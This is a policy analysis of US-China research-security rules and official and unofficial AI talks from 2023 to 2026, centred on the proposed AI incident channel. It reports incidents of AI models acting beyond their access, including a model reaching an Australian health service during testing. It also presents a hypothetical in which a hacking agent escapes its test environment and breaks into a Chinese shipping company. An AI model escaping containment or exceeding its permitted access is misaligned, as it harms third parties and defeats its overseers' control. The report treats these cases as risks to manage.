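*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared researchers by ethnicity instead of by past partners. The output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8–11%, and they were 10% more likely to leave. The study found no such fall among researchers based in China. It concludes that formal policy changes alone cannot explain these results and attributes them partly to a sense of hostility. NBER's summary, *US-China, STEM Researchers, and Students*, traces the rise in tensions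 to 2015, three years before the China Initiative. The estimates therefore include the effects of political rhetoric and public hostility as well as the rules, so repealing any one rule might not undo the damage.

### Scientists who changed topics

Gang Chen moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics after his prosecution collapsed. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how common such moves were and whether they helped. They matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 others whose foreign partners were all from other countries. The two groups had similar fields, funding and citations before 2019.

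Afterwards, the scientists with ties to China received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others. They also moved further from their old topics, a shift that began in 2019, before the pandemic. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new papers with those cited in earlier ones, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no journals in common).

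Scientists with ties to China who kept their research topics had a significant shortfall in federal funding, while those who changed topics did not. But changing topics brought no such benefit to scientists of Asian descent or to those early in their careers, and in the most sensitive fields it was associated with even larger losses. Scientists were not randomly assigned to new topics, so those who changed may have had more options to begin with. Their papers on unfamiliar subjects also tended to receive fewer citations.

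The funding gap has at least two possible causes, and grant records cannot separate them. Reviewers may have marked down applicants with ties to China, or those applicants may have stopped applying, as many in Xie's survey said they wanted to. Li and colleagues attribute the differences after 2018 to political tensions because the groups matched beforehand. The matching does not justify that conclusion for the years after 2019, when the pandemic was disrupting joint work with China in particular. It also left out nearly half of the eligible scientists with ties to China, so the result may not hold for them.

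### Whether the rules reached the sensitive fields

*The Securitization of Science* found that the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell least in fields with military uses. Its author, Caroline Wagner, suggests that scientists kept their valuable partnerships and gave up the ones that mattered least to them. If so, the rules mostly ended collaborations that were of least concern to officials.

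Wagner also looked for signs that Chinese computer scientists had begun to describe their work more cautiously. Between 2014–2017 and 2019–2023, "facial recognition" disappeared from a sample of their titles and abstracts, while its use worldwide fell by about half. "Jamming" became half as common in Chinese papers but nearly five times as common worldwide. However, "drone" became seven times as common in the Chinese papers, and the use of words with military uses grew faster overall in those papers than in the rest of the field. Authors trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to write more about drones, so this part of the evidence is weak.

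The study covers China's work with all countries, and Wagner says it cannot attribute any change to a particular policy. It also misses projects that scientists never started, because these leave no papers. Its data, like those of the other studies, end before the Pentagon listed Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The studies' estimates come from a period when investigators pursued individual scientists, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a ban on whole universities.

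## Official talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

While both governments tightened the rules on scientists, they also began talking about AI. They have twice agreed to open official talks, under Joe Biden in 2023 and Donald Trump in 2026. Most of what they have put in writing is about the talks themselves, such as their name and the date of the next meeting. The main exceptions are a 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and a plan for an AI incident channel.

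### From San Francisco to Geneva

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Officials had spent months preparing for the decision, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). They needed another six months to arrange the first meeting, which took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024.

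Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, so the American technology specialists met with experts on the United States. Some officials from agencies that regulate AI also took part. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argues that talks would have more substance if such regulators met their counterparts more often.

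The Americans wanted to discuss AI's dangers and raised what they saw as China's misuse of the technology. They also stressed the value of keeping communication open. In AI talks generally, the US government sought voluntary standards and agreement on specific threats, such as autonomous weapons, biological warfare that uses AI, and advanced hardware or software reaching terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors.

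China wanted Washington to ease its limits on advanced chips and other technology. It also proposed joint AI research and a larger UN role in setting AI rules, partly to keep American companies and the US government from having decisive influence. China-US Focus expected Washington to refuse both looser controls and joint development because the technology has military uses. The amended STA, which the two governments signed seven months later, excludes AI.

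The meeting ended without a joint statement. Both governments said they were glad to have exchanged views, but they described their goals differently. The Americans wanted AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", while the Chinese wanted it to be "beneficial, safe, and fair". "Fair" probably referred to access to technology, since the Chinese delegation also objected to export controls at the meeting.

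In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, said the United States wanted to continue the talks. He suggested that the two governments could compare how they align frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) with human values. The governments did not hold a second meeting.

### Explanations for the failure

Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and used to work on China policy in government, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. He wants officials to agree on both before they meet again.

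This explains part of the failure, but six months is a long time to settle an agenda. The Chinese officials surely knew that Chhabra and Center had not come to relax chip controls, and the Americans knew that China objected to the controls. Better preparation would have exposed this disagreement earlier but would not have resolved it.

Project Syndicate attributes the two sides' different approaches to the Geneva meeting to how each country governs AI. The US government has limited power over private uses of AI but broad power over military uses and, arguably, over chip exports, so its officials came to discuss dangers they could do something about. In China, the party leadership controls any important talks with Washington, and it saw the meeting as a matter of US-China relations first and AI second. Chinese officials therefore saw little sense in discussing AI risks separately from export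 controls, as the Americans wanted to do.

Many Chinese specialists also thought the American approach was insincere, or a way to keep China in second place. They thought the risks Washington described were distant, while chip controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Talks cannot easily dispel this suspicion, because an American official who sincerely fears AI-designed weapons and one who wants to slow China down would ask for much the same things.

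### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government put this in its own written account of the meeting, but they signed no agreement.

The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. If that is right, the talks achieved more than Hass acknowledges. But the newsletter does not explain how they led to the statement, and officials had mostly talked past each other in Geneva six months earlier.

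The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not software that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response, though such software could strongly influence a leader who has only minutes to decide. The statement also gives neither country a way to check whether the other is complying. This narrow scope probably made agreement possible, since neither government had to give up anything it was known to want.

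Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, sees the statement as a starting point. Sun proposes bringing in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and having the United States and China work out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would also have to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

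### Declarations that both countries backed

The two governments have found it easier to agree in larger groups. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, and both attended the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. That year the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored, and a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

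None of these texts is binding, and agreement on military AI has been harder to reach. By June 2024 more than 50 governments had endorsed an American-drafted declaration on responsible military use of AI, but China had declined to sign. Its refusal makes the nuclear statement more notable, because China agreed in person with Biden to a small part of what it would not sign as a general code.

### The break in talks and the Beijing summit

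The two governments held no further official talks on AI risks for about two years. Biden left office in January 2025, and Trump escalated a trade war with China that year. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the talks to resume. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.

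Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Two days later the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). On May 19, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

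Guo said that the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but did not say what the dialogue would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. The two sides' emphasis differed as it had in Geneva, with the Chinese spokesman mentioning development first and the American official talking about a threat.

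The gap between the two sides was somewhat narrower than in 2024. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had proposed a "race to the top" on safety. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University named cyberattacks and biological threats from non-state actors among the most pressing risks, much as Bessent did. Xiao called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects where the two countries clearly share a risk, such as methods for testing the safety of AI models.

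Even so, China could see an American proposal for "halting proliferation" of powerful models as a proposal to restrict Chinese companies' products, and resist it. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, including criminals. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that security must not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange and other civilian activity. Cai also said that China would not accept rules for assessing risk that the United States had defined alone.

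Chinese and American analysts differed in tone about the summit. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks and called the long-term prospects promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford University, described the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), Beijing wanted to extend the truce in the trade war and head off new tariffs and export controls. If so, China had a reason to welcome AI talks whether or not they made AI safer.

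Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm that timetable. On July 1, Hass still referred to them as upcoming. The next official discussion of AI that either side reported took place on September 20, about 18 weeks after Trump left Beijing.

### New York and Washington in September

That discussion took place in New York, during trade consultations that Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer held with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names no AI official from either country. Despite its title, the report mentions the AI discussion only in its last sentence.

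*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington wanted the meeting to advance its proposal for a system through which the two countries would alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent concentrated on setting it up.

Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. At the White House on September 24, he told Trump that the United States and China, as two leading AI powers, could compete but had even more reason to cooperate, and should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also said they should work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI mattered to humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Sputnik's Chinese-language service, part of the Russian state news agency, reported these remarks.

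Xi combined a safety message with a complaint, because "guarding against each other" is a fair description of export controls and research security rules. China's position had therefore changed less since Geneva than headlines about human control suggested.

The American position had changed more. In 2024 Biden's officials had spoken of building "guardrails" with China, but Trump did not want new ones. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and that Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments".

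The summit produced the new dialogue and the plan for an incident channel, but Greer's remark is still defensible because neither requires companies or militaries to change what they do.

### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, September 25. The Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. The passages are nearly identical, so officials probably negotiated a common text and then adjusted it for their own audiences.

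| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "The two countries established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | Views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
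| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The oddest difference is over the name of the technology. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. Xinhua's list of the eight results includes no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo still referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Either Xi agreed to the term and Chinese officials ignored it, or the White House overstated what Xi had said.

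The difference in dates could have mattered more, because a meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Sputnik translated "by November" into Chinese as "before November", which would have ruled out a meeting in November. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so both were counting an earlier one, most likely the talks in New York.

Both texts mention benefits as well as risks. This lets China bring up development and access to technology, subjects the Americans had tried to keep out of the Geneva talks, but it does not oblige the Americans to offer anything in return.

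The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". AI is the seventh of the statement's eight items. The statement separately covers a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, so the AI dialogue may not be the place to discuss military AI.

Within days, officials also described the dialogue's wider purpose in incompatible ways. Guo called it an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and said the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two governments could still agree on a warning system, but probably not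 on what the talks should lead to.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10. The Straits Times reported that, besides the general aim of reducing risks and misunderstandings, he expected the two governments to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control.

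In May, Bessent spoke mainly of non-state actors. By late September he had added AI agents that escape human control to the American agenda, and he later added testing. This brought Washington closer to what Chinese experts had been requesting. Xiao wanted technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and Cai had listed methods for testing models among the things the two countries could share on equal terms. But Bessent was describing what Washington expected, and no published agreement commits either country to share tests.

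Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the APEC summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) noted that the United States had tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just beforehand. The leaders' public positions had barely changed since September. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

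The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, because armies use AI for many purposes besides nuclear weapons.

It is unclear how far the understanding extends, because Bessent described it in two ways in the same sentence. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first phrase would forbid a navy from letting a ship's software shoot down incoming drones without waiting for an order, but the second would probably allow it. Militaries are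 more likely to accept the second, weaker version, because a person may be too slow to stop a drone.

Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. VOA reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned it. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Xi had used almost the same words in September about AI in general, so the phrase does not confirm a new commitment on weapons. The nuclear statement covers much less, but both governments put it in writing, while the only evidence for the broader promise is Bessent's word.

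### Whether the November round took place

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that officials held a separate session of the 2026 AI dialogue in November. Neither government has announced a delegation, an agenda or a result. Reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents' conversation and Bessent's later comments on it.

The governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. Bessent had said before the summit that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and in their September texts the governments had promised only an "exchange", a term broad enough to cover such a conversation. But the presidents also had a trade truce to discuss and are very unlikely to have compared methods for testing AI models, the practical work Bessent had promised nine days earlier. Specialists may also have met privately, but they have published nothing.

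After seven years of unofficial talks with Chinese experts, Hass describes progress as "jagged", with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by a sudden advance. The official talks may follow the same pattern, although they have had far fewer meetings. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

### Economic officials in charge

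The dispute over the agenda, which began in Geneva, has changed now that Bessent and He lead the talks. Chinese negotiators can now raise chips without changing the subject of the meeting. This suits China's view that AI cannot be separated from the rest of the relationship, even if Washington chose the arrangement for other reasons.

It suits Chinese experts less well. Cai wants reciprocal exchanges on AI incidents, deepfake detection and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. Sun would also cover AI's effects on employment and its use in public health. These topics require engineers and regulators, and neither government has said which of its technical agencies will take part.

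An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of Beijing's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, explains why such people might be needed soon. It cites Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, as evidence that AI is advancing quickly, and warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Hass thinks the most promising subject for the official talks is the use of AI to strengthen cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure such as electricity grids. David Edelman of MIT, Hass's guest on the podcast, said Chinese experts also worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but he doubted that the two presidents could discuss something so sensitive.

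So far, the economic officials have achieved more in their own field. At the Washington summit they agreed on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods, and the White House said that China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028. The new Board of Trade, which will manage the tariff cuts, began work that week.

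## The channel for AI incidents

The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is the most practical idea from the official talks. Ideally, one government would use it to warn the other about an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. The two governments have published almost nothing about how the channel would work.

### What the governments have announced

Bessent's statements leave some doubt about how much the two sides have settled. On September 20 he described the channel as a "notification mechanism" that the United States had proposed, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). The next morning Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Later that day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed on a hotline or "incident line", according to Phoenix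 TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Both governments confirmed an agreement that week. Yet on October 3, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. The governments had probably agreed to have a line, but Washington had not yet proposed the procedures.

Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel in his speech of November 10. The line would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The words "promptly" and "serious" are the only public guidance on how fast a warning must go out and which incidents warrant one. Stan pointed out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. A week after the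 speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement on who would staff the line or what either side should do after an alert. Neither government has supplied these details since. The main AI news from Shenzhen concerned human control of military decisions.

China has not named the body that would answer on the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, noted this in September and said the channel was still a concept. On October 8 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the AI dialogue would first meet. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking "the competent department" but did not say which one, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

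It is also unclear whose incidents the line would cover. As Bessent described it, each government would report on its own country's models. But if a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might learn of it only after others did. According to Brown, Bessent said on *The Axios Show* that the New York talks had covered misuse by non-state actors as well as uncontrolled agents. Washington may therefore want the line to carry warnings about both.

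Military mistakes are another doubtful case. Huxiu retells a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. No model had escaped, but the error could have started a fight between the two countries' armed forces.

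The commentary suggests that this near miss led to the channel, because CNN published its report two days before the New York talks. Neither government has made that connection, and two days is very little time to prepare a diplomatic proposal.

### What a warning has to pass through

A government cannot warn anyone until a company notices that something has gone wrong, and the victim may notice first. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would have more reason to suspect one in the same position.

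The company must then tell its own government. Bessent said in October that American reviews of AI models were voluntary. California's frontier AI law of 2025 gave large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too long for a warning meant to prevent a crisis. China's rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, give many network operators between one and four hours to report a serious one. But they were written for companies reporting incidents on their own networks, so an AI developer whose agent has broken into somebody else's network might not think of them.

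Officials must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 cases of AI acting outside human control in July 2026, according to Huxiu. That is about ten a day worldwide, and an office that received a warning about each one would soon stop reading them. If officials passed on only incidents that threatened war, the line might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked.

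Health officials have dealt with a similar problem. Under the WHO's International Health Regulations, a government asks four questions about an outbreak: is it serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, and could it lead to limits on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. In an AI version, governments could ask whether the system acted against its developer's instructions, whether it reached computers in the other country, whether those computers matter to public safety or defence, and whether the system is still running.

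Such questions would narrow, but not end, the dispute over who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security. According to Huxiu, the two sides have not settled this, and China does not want one side to set the definition. The sender could use that power to keep quiet about anything embarrassing, and the receiver could use it to demand details of every accident in the other country's laboratories.

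The recipient also needs proof of who sent the message. AI can now imitate a minister's voice, so an unexpected call is weak evidence of the caller's identity. A text message encrypted with keys that the two governments exchanged in advance is safer, and it leaves a record that both can translate carefully.

Whoever receives an alert must be able to understand it. They might read that an agent used a stolen password, copied itself to a rented server and may still be running there. Bessent's and He Lifeng's trade staffs are unlikely to know how to respond. The US cybersecurity agency and China's national computer emergency team would be more obvious choices, with a way to reach political leaders if the incident got worse.

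Finally, the receiver has to reply. A bare acknowledgement is the least useful reply, though it does confirm that the warning arrived. A better one would say whether the activity has stopped and name an engineer to call. Neither government has promised to reply.

### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compares the channel to a nuclear hotline in its headline. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to the original hotline, because American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement on June 20, 1963, and the line opened on August 30. It carried text by teleprinter, although films show a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages around the clock to find faults before a crisis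 occurred.

American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in earnest during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, which Israel said was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going only to investigate. Soviet forces in the area might otherwise have mistaken the aircraft for an American attack on Egypt. An AI alert would serve much the same purpose, by telling a rival the reason for an alarming event it can see.

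A less famous agreement, signed in September 1971, is an even closer model. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. The agreement specified which incidents to report, how quickly to report them and what the weapon's owner had to do, and the AI announcements contain none of these in usable form.

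Either government could still lie over the hotline. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although the Afghan leader had just been killed in the Soviet assault. Carter publicly called the explanation false.

### Lines to Beijing

The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998. American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, and killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton called to apologise, but President Jiang Zemin did not take a call for about a week. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. American diplomats spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who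 would talk to them while China held the American plane's 24 crew members.

A telephone link between the two defence ministries followed in 2008. On February 4, 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said the Americans had acted irresponsibly by using force and had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, had complained that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room.

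Chinese officials argue that the United States causes crises by sending ships and aircraft close to China, and that hotlines make it easier to keep doing this. American officials say their Chinese counterparts compare hotlines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. China also uses silence to show anger. In addition, Chinese officers and diplomats often can't say anything until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which may take days.

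But China has sometimes answered. In October 2020, after American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol, and Li took both calls. China had a strong interest in hearing from Milley, whereas in 1999 and 2023 an early conversation would mainly have helped Washington calm a dispute in which China considered itself the injured party.

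The arrangement closest to AI dates from September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They set up a dialogue between ministers to review how quickly and well each side responded, with a hotline for requests that ran into trouble. Officials met that December, agreed on guidelines for making requests and planned a joint exercise. They met twice more in 2016. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with another, which was held once, in October 2017, and lapsed as relations worsened. There is no public account of the hotline being used to defuse a crisis.

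This was still a better design than anything yet published for AI, because officials had a form to fill in and ministers who would ask why an answer was late. They had guidelines within about ten weeks of the 2015 summit, whereas the AI channel has no published procedures ten weeks after the 2026 Washington summit.

### A hypothetical escape

In a hypothetical case, an American AI company is testing an agent's hacking skills on a simulated company. It is 6 p.m. on a winter Friday in San Francisco and 10 a.m. on Saturday in the Chinese port of Ningbo. The agent gets onto the real internet through a badly configured connection and finds a Ningbo shipping company that resembles the simulated one.

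| Hours since the escape | The American AI company | The Chinese shipping company | The two governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Sees what looks like a normal test | Records a few failed logins | Know nothing |
| 1–2 | Gets an automatic alert about outgoing traffic | Sees an employee's account copying cargo schedules | Know nothing |
| 2–4 | Stops the agent and finds Chinese addresses in its logs, but cannot rule out a second copy | Traces the intruder to rented servers in Singapore and reports a break-in | Beijing knows of a foreign intrusion at a port; Washington knows nothing |
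| 4–8 | Consults its lawyers, then calls a US official | Finds that the copied schedules include supplies for the Chinese navy | Beijing suspects American spies; Washington has half the story |
| 8–12 | Confirms that no copy is running and hands over its logs | Shuts down its network, leaving ships waiting | Washington can explain the event, but Beijing may already have chosen a response |

By the fourth hour, the evidence available to China points towards a state attack. The intruder is skilled, struck at a weekend and came through servers in a third country, as spies often do. Once investigators find the naval supplies, the agent's random choice of target looks deliberate. If they later trace the rented servers to an American AI company that also works for the Pentagon, the true explanation will sound like a cover story. Washington could deny involvement, but it would do so whether or not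 it was guilty.

Christopher LaRoche described this danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to EconoTimes's summary, the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical event as an attack.

A useful warning could go out in the fourth hour if the company had a duty to report the incident at once and an official had authority to send the warning. It would give the addresses the AI agent used, the minute engineers stopped it and the name of a contact. The shipping company could compare these details with its own records. A match would show that the Americans were offering evidence before anyone had accused them, which spies rarely do. It would not prove that the break-in was an accident, because a spy agency would know the same facts.

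An alert sent quickly is more likely to be wrong. If Washington says that the agent has stopped and a second copy then appears in Ningbo, Beijing will trust the next message less. Washington should therefore state plainly in the first alert what the company has not yet established.

If the escape happened at a Chinese company instead, the company's report might reach Beijing sooner. But Beijing might not pass it on to Washington, because it would have to admit to its main rival that a Chinese company had lost control of its technology. The developer might also have reasons to hide the escape from Beijing, similar to those of the local officials who hid SARS cases from the central government in 2003.

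### Whether the line would work

China-US Focus called an AI hotline "of questionable value" in 2024 because of the trouble with earlier crisis lines. The record supports this doubt, especially the case of the Belgrade embassy bombing, when Jiang would not take Clinton's call even though Clinton was admitting fault.

Sending a written alert to a technical office could avoid some of this, because the alert would arrive even if no leader wanted to talk, whereas Clinton needed Jiang to pick up a telephone. The office could acknowledge the alert under standing orders, without a political decision. Regular tests and minor notices would show early on whether anyone was reading the messages. Beijing might still not reply helpfully, and a government that was angry enough could order the office to stay silent.

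China may also want the line more than it wanted the military ones. According to Brown, Bessent said on *The Axios Show* that Beijing had not realised how powerful its own open models were until incidents such as one in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, and it suits an American proposal. Still, such a leak would give China a practical reason to want warnings from abroad.

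A government could also use the line to lie. It might break into a rival's network, then apologise and falsely blame an escaped AI agent. It could do this through an embassy too, but an official channel might make the story more believable. The best protection is for each alert to include details the receiver can check, and for the sender to help with the clean-up. A spy agency would struggle to hand over full logs without exposing itself, and repeated accidents at sensitive targets such as naval suppliers would be hard to believe. The receiver should treat an alert as evidence to weigh, much as Carter weighed Brezhnev's explanation and rejected it.

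The remaining objection is that an honest warning reveals weaknesses. A rival would learn that a particular company cannot contain its agents, perhaps before engineers have fixed the problem, and might also learn what the agents can do. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing" for this reason, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments would start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later.

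In the Ningbo case, Washington would give up little by sharing selectively. The Chinese company can already see from its own records how the agent got in, and Washington need not explain in the alert how it got out of the test. Sharing is harder when the victim has not noticed the escape, because the warning itself would show a rival where to look. A government that follows its usual instincts about secrecy would keep quiet, and nothing published so far would stop it unless the two sides agree otherwise beforehand.

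## Unofficial expert dialogues on AI

American and Chinese experts worked through hypothetical AI accidents together years before their governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. They met in Track 2 dialogues, where nobody speaks for a government. The best documented of these, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), began in October 2019 and had included 14 meetings by June 2026.

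### How a Track 2 dialogue runs

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a conference in July 2019. After a session on AI, the Brookings visitors asked Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), where both teams explained their methods. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue at Brookings, recalled that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while the two sides hardly communicated about AI.

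Each institution chooses its own team and keeps much of it from round to round. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official until 2023, has led the Americans since leaving government. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels, a specialist in military law and an engineer who studies how people work with computers. It adds that a few "important team members" prefer to stay anonymous.

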